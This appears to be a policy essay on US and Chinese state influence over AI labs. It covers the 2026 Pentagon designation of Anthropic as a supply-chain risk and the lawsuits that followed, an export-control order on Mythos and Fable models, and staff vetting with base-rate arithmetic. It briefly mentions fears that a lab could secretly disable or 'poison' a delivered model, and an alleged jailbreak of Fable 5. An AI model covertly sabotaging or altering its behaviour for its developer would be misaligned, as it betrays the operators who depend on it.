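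The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation on social media and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), the negotiations had stalled over the two exceptions alone, and the company had not yet heard directly from the Pentagon or the White House about the status of the talks.

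A supply-chain-risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose products someone could use to sabotage or subvert its systems. Officials usually reserve it for companies from unfriendly countries, such as China's Huawei, according to Semafor's *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Hegseth formally determined that Anthropic was such a risk on March 3. The next day, Emil Michael, the undersecretary who had written the case against Anthropic, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

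### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures later that month and ruled largely for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott the company.

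Lin relied partly on the government's changing explanations. Michael's four-page memorandum had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. After Anthropic showed that it couldn't access a model after delivery, the government argued instead that a future version might arrive "poisoned". Michael had also listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

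The other case went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington under a 2018 procurement security law. In April the judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 they upheld the designation, ABC News reported in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

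The vote was 2-1. The 2018 law is broader than the one in Lin's case, and the majority read it to cover anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever their motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion as accepting that Anthropic shapes Claude "with noble intentions". But the company trains each new version, and the majority thought the Pentagon couldn't be expected to keep using an old one forever.

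The two courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Lin thought it was punishing Anthropic for speaking publicly. The appeals majority thought it was responding to the company's refusal to accept a contract term, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. If the majority is right, a lab can criticize the government freely but takes a serious risk by putting conditions on its sales to the military.

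In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read the 2018 law as aimed at deliberate subversion and warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The majority's reasoning could also apply to other labs. At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao emphasized that AI models are unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other model whose workings are opaque. If opacity is most of the danger, a defense secretary could designate almost any lab and would have to choose among them on other grounds.

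On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the September ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The company also warned that other American businesses could face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026) predicts in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast, but they make the September ruling look less final.

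### Pressure from a customer

The Pentagon pressured Anthropic mainly as a customer. It stopped buying from the company, told its contractors to stop too, and threatened to compel supply. There is no public evidence that anyone threatened to withhold warnings about spies or to refuse help with an investigation, and it isn't publicly known whether Anthropic still has its facility clearance. So the dispute doesn't show the government using protection to pressure a lab.

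Security cooperation seems to have continued. In April, Anthropic briefed officials at several agencies on Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity work, and discussed collaborating on it with the White House. According to news reports that Lin cites, the NSA had begun deploying the model. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, whose head had declared Anthropic a risk about six weeks earlier.

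Anthropic expected the measures, if they stood, to cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and several billion dollars in 2026. It still refused to give up its two limits, so it probably wouldn't give them up to keep receiving briefings. A smaller lab, or one in the middle of a spy case, might.

The dispute leaves little doubt that the last of the four conditions is met. The government wants things from labs that have nothing to do with protecting them, and officials were prepared to get those things by using a power designed against foreign sabotage. Labs have good reason to consider this when deciding how much to rely on those officials.

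### Ending contracts under NSPM-11

Three months after the designation, Trump issued the White House memorandum NSPM-11, which includes a general instruction on ending companies' contracts. Under Section 3(b), if a company shows a repeated "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, the defense secretary, the Director of National Intelligence and other agency heads must have its contracts terminated as far as the law allows, including its work as a subcontractor. An agency can end a contract "for default" if the company is at fault, or "for convenience" without any breach.

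One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable or materially modify a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Such interference closely resembles what Michael said he feared from Claude. But the memorandum doesn't require companies to permit every lawful use. A lab that states its limits openly and can't interfere with a delivered model could reasonably argue that it complies, although an official might cite the policy of making frontier models "broadly available" to national security staff.

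The memorandum also commits agencies to following civil liberties and privacy law. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) calls this "lip service". If EPIC is right, a supplier's own ban on mass surveillance protects the public more than it would under a stricter government, but section 3(b) makes such a ban harder to keep.

Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year when a relationship is necessary for national security. Examples of such relationships include threat intelligence sharing, so a lab could lose its other government work and still exchange warnings. The agency head must report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days.

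This exception matters more for classified intelligence than for unclassified warnings, which the FBI can give by telephone even to a company that sells the government nothing. A lab that loses its last classified contract may also lose the basis for its facility clearance, and then its access to classified warnings. Pressure from a customer could therefore end a lab's protection without anyone deciding to withdraw it.

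Officials can use the exception to prevent that, but they don't have to, and it is temporary. The defense secretary could end a lab's contracts and then decide whether to preserve its intelligence sharing. A threat intelligence agreement not tied to a sale would leave the lab less exposed.

### Former officials inside the labs

A government can also influence a lab without threats, through former officials who hold positions there. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the NSA, sits on OpenAI's board. Constantin reports that Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA, and Roy Blunt, a former senator. A board member can vote to dismiss the chief executive, while a council member can only advise. A head of corporate security may have more influence than either over what happens to an employee under suspicion.

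Former officials bring knowledge that labs badly need, including how a foreign service recruits people and whom to call when it does. They also have friends at their old agencies. A former NSA director on a lab's board can give the agency's view a sympathetic hearing without being ordered to. Federal ethics law limits how soon former senior officials may lobby their old agencies, to protect the government from private influence. It does little to stop an agency from calling its former head about a company's plans.

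The public evidence doesn't suggest that former officials simply do what the government wants. Anthropic set up its council in 2025 but defied the Pentagon a few months later. A group of former intelligence and military officials protested the designation in an open letter, and retired senior officers and former service secretaries filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Former officials may also be better at recognizing when a government demand has no legal force.

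Still, the dispute was public, and many of these people objected to the government's methods on principle. Quiet advice to delay a release or drop a research project would leave no public record. Labs could reduce the risk by having directors report contacts with their former agencies and stay out of decisions in which those agencies have a direct interest.

### What protectors learn about a lab

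An agency that helps protect a lab from spies will learn things that are useful for other purposes. A red team testing the defenses around a training cluster may learn when the next model will be ready. Agents investigating a researcher may read messages in which colleagues complain about management or discuss a safety problem that the lab hasn't disclosed. If a procurement office learned of the training schedule, it would know how badly the lab needed a contract before the next release.

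It's unclear whether, or how often, agencies pass on such information. The reported pause in cryptography research shows that intelligence officials can know enough about a lab's unpublished work to ask for changes, but not how they found out. The labs may have told them. There is no evidence that anyone threatened to withhold help from a lab that refused.

A lab could ask for a written agreement before letting a red team in, specifying what the agency may keep and who may see it, including whether procurement and regulatory staff may. Such terms are hard to enforce against an intelligence agency, but they at least set rules for its officials, which a friendly relationship alone doesn't.

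### National security as a lab's defense

Closeness to the federal government can also make a lab more independent of other groups. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws and proposed voluntary cooperation between companies and the federal government instead. It also described American companies' freedom to train on copyrighted material as a matter of national security. If the White House had agreed, state legislators and authors would have had less say over OpenAI.

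A lab sometimes has good security reasons to resist disclosure or regulation. It shouldn't publish details of its defenses because a journalist asks for them, and separate rules in 50 US states might slow down security work. But a lab with intelligence partners can also cite threats that its critics can't check. One reasonable test is whether the lab will show the sensitive material to a regulator or evaluator with suitable clearance. If it refuses that too, it probably has a reason other than secrecy.

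### The case for accepting more state control

A lab can't enforce limits on how its model is used once the weights have been stolen. Anthropic's two limits bound the Pentagon because the Pentagon had signed a contract. A foreign army that stole Claude would have no such contract, and could use it for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of its own country's people. On this view, a lab that turns down government protection to preserve its principles may end up less able to apply them.

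This argument strongly supports accepting state protection, but it doesn't justify agreeing to whatever else the state asks for. The state can help a lab catch foreign spies without the lab having to permit every lawful military use of its models.

A harder argument concerns who should decide, since voters can remove a president but almost nobody outside a lab can remove its chief executive. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to the Trump administration, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer argues that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but shouldn't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping a "private veto" over lawful operations.

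The state may also be the only body able to stop reckless managers. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 but couldn't keep him out, and a future board that wanted to halt a dangerous project might fail in the same way. Outside evaluators have no power to halt a project, but a government can do it, with a court order if necessary.

Whether more state control would make labs safer depends heavily on what the state wants. In the dispute over Claude, the Pentagon pushed a lab to drop restrictions that its managers thought necessary for safety. In the cryptography case, intelligence officials reportedly asked several labs to slow down work the officials considered dangerous. The same government did both in the same year, so more state control could make labs either more cautious or less.

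Thayer's point about accountability also applies better to laws, which Congress can debate and courts can review, than to private requests from intelligence agencies. Voters will probably never hear of those requests, so they can't judge them. This makes informal pressure through protection a particularly poor way to put labs under democratic control.

### Soft nationalization

Some writers expect these arrangements to amount to government control. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would run a project to build superintelligence by 2027 or 2028, largely because he thought start-ups couldn't secure or manage such a technology. He thought the companies might join more or less voluntarily, in a relationship similar to Boeing's with the Pentagon, so the government wouldn't need to seize them.

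In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis thought Washington would avoid full ownership of AI labs, which might damage the industry, and would add controls one at a time until its security concerns were met. A lab could keep its shareholders and name while officials gained more say in whom it hired, what it published and when it released a model.

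Recent events fit this second picture fairly well. Since June 2026 the government has offered labs protection, set terms for dropping suppliers, applied export controls to a frontier model and obtained promises about outside auditors. No federal project has absorbed the leading labs. The history of defense contractors also fits this picture.

There are three good replies. First, the government can suspend controls as well as add them, as the Pentagon did with contractor certification. Second, courts can interrupt the process, as Judge Lin did. Third, the term can be stretched to cover any regulation. Banks have examiners and must satisfy detailed security rules, but few people would say that the government runs them.

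A lab's independence is better judged by who makes the final decisions on training, release and refusal than by who owns it. By that measure, Anthropic was still independent in late 2026, because it had refused the Pentagon's demand and survived. It would have lost much of that independence if Hegseth had successfully used the Defense Production Act, even if it had remained privately owned.

Some people would welcome a government project for security reasons. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought tentatively opposed the idea in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), mainly because it would concentrate so much power. Competing labs can expose each other's failures, and a government that dislikes one lab's limits has to persuade another lab to work without them. The second safeguard is weaker than it sounds, since Hegseth told Anthropic that he had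 many other suppliers, none of which had raised its concerns.

### China's travel controls

In China, a lab's staff cannot refuse protection from foreign intelligence services. Leading AI specialists need permission from the central authorities to travel abroad, even for short private trips, according to Monitor's *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino*, a Slovenian report from September 2026. The rule covers founders of promising start-ups, managers, and lead researchers at companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. It now also covers their spouses and children, an extension that Antipov (2026) also reports in *Китай удерживает ИИ-таланты дома. Ограничения на выезд распространили на семьи*.

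The controls have grown over time. In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities were advising AI leaders to avoid visiting the United States, partly because the leaders might reveal secrets or be detained. *The Information* then reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. These press accounts describe mostly unpublished instructions, so it is hard to know how many people are affected or how often Beijing refuses permission to travel.

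On September 15, 2026, China also introduced exit bans for citizens whose illegal activities threaten national or industrial security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) sets the bans in the context of a technology race in which China and the United States accuse each other of theft. Unlike the approval system for AI specialists, the bans can apply to any citizen, and would let officials stop an engineer from leaving who isn't senior enough to be on a list.

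The four conditions explain little about this arrangement, because Chinese officials can give a lab orders whether or not it values the state's help or could get it elsewhere. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 also requires organizations and citizens to support intelligence work. Americans with security clearances accept some travel rules too, but they can get out of them by giving up the clearance. A lead researcher at DeepSeek apparently can't get out of the travel controls that way, and neither can the researcher's children.

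Travel controls probably make some kinds of spying harder, since a foreign intelligence service loses the chance to approach a researcher at a conference in Singapore. But talented people can also see that they will face these controls if they become important, so a young researcher who wants to work abroad has a good reason to leave before Beijing restricts their travel.

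## Vetting employees

Personnel vetting means checking a person's background, contacts and conduct before and during access to sensitive material. American labs, which can't stop a researcher from boarding a plane as Beijing can, rely more on vetting. In June 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that Google and OpenAI were screening staff and applicants more closely because they feared that foreign governments would use compromised workers to obtain company secrets, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*. Anthropic tells applicants in a privacy notice that it may collect more information for vetting once it decides to make an offer. No public figures show how many people the labs turn away on these grounds.

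Government help would make a lab's checks on employees better informed, but it would also make the findings harder for an employee to contest. This matters because almost everyone a lab checks is honest, and some of those honest people will fail.

### Which roles get which checks

Under graduated vetting, the depth of a check depends on how much harm the person's access could do. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an essay on how labs can employ foreign researchers within export law, proposes checking only immigration status for most staff and whether they appear on government lists of restricted people. Staff who query unreleased models, or test whether models can help with weapons or hacking, would also have their foreign contacts reviewed. The few who could move raw model weights or disable a model's safeguards would fill in a detailed questionnaire and face continuous vetting.

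The review of foreign contacts comes from the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which control military technology. Under one ITAR rule, nationality alone doesn't bar a person from access. In some cases a company can instead screen its employees for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business or financial ties. A researcher who visits her parents in Shanghai every winter and one who draws a second salary from a Shanghai university both have such contacts, and the lab has to decide how much each matters.

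The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sorts a lab's positions into five sensitivity levels, from level 1 for ordinary corporate access to level 5 for the people with custody of the weights. These levels are separate from RAND's five security levels, which describe the defenses of a whole system.

| Sensitivity level | Checks and monitoring | What the employee agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Disclosure form, periodic criminal checks, account audits | A standard confidentiality agreement and monitoring |
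| 3 | Disclosure form, closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Disclosure form, interviews with the employee and references, closer monitoring | Telling the lab about travel and needing a second person's approval for critical operations |
| 5 | Disclosure form, interviews, intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems | Special rules for handling weights and restrictions after leaving |

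A lab following the standard would screen people again every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5.

The two proposals disagree most about ordinary staff. The standard would have everyone, including payroll staff, fill in a "Private SF-86", modeled on the government's questionnaire for people who need a security clearance. The government's form is more than 100 pages long and covers subjects such as relatives abroad, debts and drug use. If a foreign intelligence service stole a lab's collection of these forms, it could use them to identify employees it could pressure. Hackers stole similar federal background-investigation records in a breach that the government disclosed in 2015. This risk alone makes Just Security's lighter check for most staff seem wiser.

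It's also unclear how many people would need the top level of vetting. The draft standard describes level 5 as a tier for custodians of the weights, but it requires level 5 for anyone who enters a secure zone without an escort, and it puts every access point to the protected network inside such a zone. Researchers develop models on that network, so a lab that followed the draft literally would probably have to put most of them through the most intrusive check.

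Monitoring employees after hiring matters at least as much as the first check. Aldrich Ames had worked for the CIA for more than 20 years when he began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, so a check at the start of his career could not have caught him. He passed two lie-detector tests while he was spying.

### The federal guidelines

For the most sensitive roles, Just Security suggests adapting the criteria federal officials use to decide who may hold a security clearance. Those criteria are the 13 guidelines in Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), which took effect in June 2017. Three concern allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference (conduct that favors another country). The others cover finances, criminal conduct, personal conduct, sexual behavior, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, outside activities, the handling of protected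 information and the use of computer systems.

Each guideline lists facts that raise a concern and facts that reduce it. If an applicant's brother works for a foreign defense ministry, the official considers which country it is, how close the applicant is to him, and whether the applicant has ties to the United States strong enough to withstand pressure. Officials are supposed to judge the whole person, so one bad fact doesn't necessarily disqualify an applicant. But they must resolve any remaining doubt in favor of national security, which means against the applicant.

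A lab would need to adapt SEAD 4 considerably. Only US citizens can normally hold a clearance, so the foreign-influence guideline is designed mainly for Americans who have some relatives or property abroad. A Chinese researcher on a work visa may have an entire family in China. If the lab applied the guideline strictly, it would reject nearly everyone in that position and learn little about any of them. The rule that any doubt be resolved in favor of national security also suits the government, which usually has other candidates for a post, better than a lab trying to hire one of perhaps a dozen people who can do a particular kind of research.

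Officials also have better sources than a lab. They consult intelligence files and run automated checks of cleared people against criminal, financial and other records. The SL5 standard limits its version of these checks to sources that a private company can lawfully use.

### Deemed exports and technology control plans

Export law divides a lab's staff much more crudely, by immigration status and nationality. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that if a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This "deemed export" may need a license from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. US citizens and green-card holders don't count as foreign persons.

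Two engineers from Shenzhen can have different access rights at the same lab. One with a green card can read a controlled chip design, while one on a work visa may have to wait for a license, even though a foreign intelligence service could put pressure on the parents of either.

Companies manage this with a technology control plan, a written procedure that sets out who may access controlled technology and on what conditions. Defense contractors, chipmakers and research universities have used such plans for decades. The bureau looks for commitment from management, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. The company identifies which of its technology the law controls and which employees count as foreign persons, then keeps those employees from accessing that technology until it has a license or an exception.

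An AI model complicates the first step because it can produce controlled information on request. Just Security argues that some of a frontier model's answers could be controlled technology even if the model isn't, and that internal models are the bigger worry because they are usually more capable and less restricted than public ones. A lab would need to record employees' prompts and the model's responses, whereas an ordinary plan records who opened which file.

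Some cases would still need a license. Each application covers one person and includes a résumé, and the employee must stay off the controlled work until the government decides. There are exceptions for some technology and for citizens of partner countries, but no comparable exception for Chinese citizens. For military technology under ITAR, the government's policy is to deny licenses for Chinese citizens. Just Security therefore expects that labs may have to keep Chinese citizens out of certain tests, such as those that try to extract weapons information from a model, while letting them use the model for other work.

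### The letter of June 12, 2026

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that made no such distinctions. It required an individual license before any export or transfer of the company's Mythos or Fable models, including deemed exports, to any destination or "to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, who lost access.

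Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all customers. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around its safeguards. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed a few minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could also find.

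Administration officials gave a different account, saying that Amazon had raised the jailbreaking problem and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). They were also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). None of these concerns was about Anthropic's employees, who lost access only because the order restricted it by nationality.

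Lutnick eased the order on June 26 with a second letter, which let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's own from the license requirement. The letter didn't mention Fable 5, a weaker version of the same model. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, including those on deemed exports, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. So the order kept foreign staff from Mythos 5 for two weeks and from Fable 5 for 18 days.

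In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to a letter described in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises.

The order's legality is doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. That rule fits poorly with an order covering the citizens of every country. The Commerce Department had also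 advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code behind it, was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers.

For employees, the legal question depends on what they can access. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that someone who types a question and reads an answer never sees the weights or the source code, so it's a stretch to say that Anthropic has released the model's technology to them. But according to the essay, access to the weights themselves probably is a release. The government's case is therefore strongest for employees with that access, the same small group that graduated vetting would examine most closely.

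While it lasted, the order made vetting irrelevant, because it cut off a French researcher who had passed every check but not an American whom the security team distrusted. Just Security cites reporting by *The Information* that administration officials had earlier considered barring foreign staff at American labs from frontier models, and that the industry's objections kept the idea out of an executive order in June. After what happened on June 12, a lab may avoid giving a foreign researcher a job it can't quickly hand to someone else, even if no rule requires this.

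### When the agency keeps the evidence

The administration had offered labs help with vetting in its memorandum NSPM-11 a week before the letter. If agencies act on that offer, the most important change may be who sees the evidence.

A California lab that hires a background-check company to investigate an applicant must usually follow the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act. It has to disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, get the applicant's written permission and let the applicant request a copy of the report. These rules help applicants correct errors, such as a criminal record that belongs to someone else with the same name, but a report on possible ties to a foreign service could show an applicant whom that service had recruited what the lab had noticed. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organization that works against economic espionage, told the Senate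 Judiciary Committee that the law can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence at all.

Just Security suggests that the agency could avoid this by keeping the sensitive information and sending the lab only a recommendation about the person's access. The California law covers only companies that compile reports for a fee, so it probably wouldn't apply to a federal agency that gave its advice for free. The essay also proposes that Congress override the state's procedures for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs and leave them in place for everyone else. Such a law would at least be public and have a stated scope, whereas an agency could start sending recommendations without anyone outside noticing.

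An agency's recommendation is only advice, but a lab would find it hard to reject. Suppose the agency advises against giving a researcher access to the weights, and managers who have worked with her for three years think this is a mistake. If they follow the advice and it is wrong, the lab loses some of her work, and nobody outside hears of it. But they would have to explain themselves to the board, the agency and perhaps Congress if they ignored it and she turned out to be a spy. Most managers would therefore follow the advice, so the agency would in effect decide who works on the model, even though it could accurately say that the decision was the lab's.

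The researcher would have little information with which to respond. Federal privacy law lets citizens and permanent residents ask an agency for its records on them, but agencies can withhold classified material, and people on temporary visas don't have this right. A lab could help by asking the agency for more than a yes or no, such as whether the concern is about money, family or conduct, and how confident the agency is. If the concern is money, the lab could then ask the researcher about her finances without revealing a source.

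### What an employee can contest

The Supreme Court considered a similar situation in *Greene v. McElroy* (1959). William Greene was an engineer and senior executive at a private company that did work for the Navy. In 1953 the government withdrew his access to classified information because of alleged associations with communists, relying partly on informants whose statements he couldn't read and whom he couldn't question. The company let him go, and he became an architectural draftsman at about a quarter of his old salary. The Court ruled against the Pentagon because neither Congress nor the president had explicitly authorized it to withdraw someone's access without letting him see and challenge such evidence. The Court didn't decide whether the Constitution would allow such a procedure.

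In 1960, after the ruling, President Dwight Eisenhower issued the executive order that still gives contractors' employees a statement of reasons and a hearing. It also lets them cross-examine witnesses, with some exceptions.

*Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) limits what a hearing can achieve. Thomas Egan, a laborer at a Trident submarine base, lost his job after the Navy denied him a clearance, citing his criminal record and past drinking. The Court held 5–3 that the board that hears federal employees' appeals couldn't review whether the Navy had judged him correctly. It reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance and that predicting who might betray secrets is a job for the executive branch. In 2013 a federal appeals court extended this rule to defense employees in "sensitive" jobs who had no access to classified information.

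Neither case settles what happens to an uncleared researcher at a lab. She resembles Greene, because she works for a private company that has acted against her based on secret evidence from the government. She could argue that NSPM-11 only mentions help with vetting and doesn't authorize anyone to end a career without showing the evidence. The government would reply that it took nothing from her and only gave its opinion. It might also cite *Egan*, though that case was about the government's own secrets and the model weights belong to the lab. The appeals court's ruling on sensitive jobs suggests that some judges would defer to the government anyway.

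Discrimination law gives her more protection, with exceptions for national security. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, an employer can escape liability for national-origin discrimination if a federal statute or executive order imposes a security requirement on the job and the person doesn't meet it. A lab that makes its own rule against hiring people born in China has no such defense. A lab following an agency's recommendation probably doesn't either, because NSPM-11 doesn't require anything of an employee. The June 12 letter imposed a requirement under a statute, so a lab would have a much better defense for excluding foreign staff while such an order was in force.

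Federal immigration law bars most employers from preferring citizens over refugees and many green-card holders, unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. Employers often make mistakes when applying export rules. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its export-compliance checks discriminated against non-citizens. The law doesn't extend this protection to people on temporary work visas, so the employees a lab is most likely to screen out are among those with the fewest ways to object.

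Nuclear power plants may offer labs the best precedent. Nevo's *Sprint* essay for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, mentions the nuclear regulator when it proposes that federal agencies design screening for AI staff and that Congress make exceptions to employment law for it. Most nuclear plants are private and most of their workers don't handle government secrets, but the regulator still requires background investigations, psychological assessments and continuing observation for people who enter the protected areas alone. It also requires the plant's owner to give anyone it refuses access the reason and offer a review by someone who took no part in the decision, which a lab could do without waiting for Congress.

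### An illustrative check of 5,000 people

A good review process matters because even an accurate check will mostly flag innocent people. For example, if a foreign service had recruited five of a lab's 5,000 employees, a check that caught 80 percent of recruits and wrongly flagged 2 percent of everyone else would flag four recruits and about 100 innocent people.

The check flags four of the five recruits and about 100 of the 4,995 honest employees, or 2 percent. About 96 percent of the roughly 104 people flagged are therefore innocent. This happens even though the check makes few mistakes, because there are nearly a thousand honest employees for every recruit.

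If *p* is the share of recruits in the group being checked, *s* the share of recruits the check catches and *f* the share of honest people it wrongly flags, then the share of flagged people who are recruits is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When recruits are rare, *sp* is much smaller than *f*(1 − *p*), so most of the people flagged are honest. The lab can raise the share who are recruits by making the check more accurate, which is hard, or by checking a group in which recruits are more common.

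Suppose the lab checks only the 250 people who can reach the weights or its most valuable training methods. The benefit depends on whether the foreign service has concentrated on them:

| | All 5,000 staff | 250 in sensitive roles, with three of the five recruits | 250 in sensitive roles, with recruits spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits in the group | 5 | 3 | 0.25 on average |
| Recruits flagged | 4 | 2.4 on average | 0.2 on average |
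| Honest people flagged | About 100 | About 5 | About 5 |
| Share of flagged people who are recruits | 4% | 33% | 4% |

Narrowing the check spares about 95 honest people in both cases, but it makes a flag much more informative only if recruits are concentrated in the sensitive group. That is plausible, because a sensible intelligence service would target people who know something useful. The lab would no longer look for the two recruits outside that group, which is acceptable only if its compartmentalization keeps them away from anything important.

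A second check on the flagged people would also help. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, it would cut the original list of 104 names to about five, three of them recruits. But two checks that both flag people for having relatives in China will be wrong about the same people. If errors were random, five rounds of screening all staff would wrongly flag nearly 10 percent of honest employees at least once, or about 480 people. If errors aren't random, roughly the same 100 people will come under suspicion every time, and many of them will probably have family abroad.

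These figures are favorable to the check. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, did a similar calculation in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) for 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a lie-detector test sensitive enough to catch eight of the ten. The test would also fail about 1,600 loyal employees, a false-alarm rate of 16 percent rather than the 2 percent used here. Nobody has published a comparable error rate for the vetting of AI researchers, and it would be difficult to measure because a lab doesn't know how many spies it has missed.

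A flag should therefore start an inquiry. A lab that dismissed everyone on the first list would lose 100 honest people to remove four of the five recruits.

### Foreign researchers and the China Initiative

Losing honest people would be especially damaging in AI because so much of the talent comes from abroad. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that, as of July 2023, roughly 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That figure overstates how many would count as foreign persons under export law, since it includes people who have since become citizens or permanent residents. Another count found that 38 percent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. The labs don't publish these figures for their own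 staff, but in April Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's national security team said that a significant number of OpenAI's employees weren't American citizens and called foreign hires a "national strategic asset". Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026) quotes her comments from *The Washington Post*.

The China Initiative, which the Justice Department ended in 2022, provides the best evidence of how suspicion affects such people. In a 2021 database of 77 cases, *MIT Technology Review* found that nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the cases included a charge of economic espionage or theft of trade secrets. Many of the academic cases concerned undisclosed ties to Chinese institutions.

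In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie, Xihong Lin and colleagues analyzed a survey of 1,304 faculty members of Chinese descent at American universities, taken between December 2021 and March 2022. Seventy-two percent said they didn't feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. An advocacy group for Asian American scholars ran the survey, and frightened people may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower. The researchers also used publication records to count the scientists of Chinese descent who left the United States, which rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021. But the number was already rising before 2018, and the pandemic and better-paid jobs in China must explain some of the increase.

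*Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), by Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues, has a stronger design. It used résumés and publications to compare ethnically Chinese students and scientists with others before and after relations between the two countries worsened. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 percent less likely to enter an American doctoral program, and those who enrolled became 4 percent less likely to stay after graduating. Many went to other English-speaking countries rather than to China. Anti-Chinese sentiment also appeared to reduce the output of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States by 2 to 6 percent. Because the period begins before the China Initiative, the study measures the effect of the wider hostility, of which the program was only a part.

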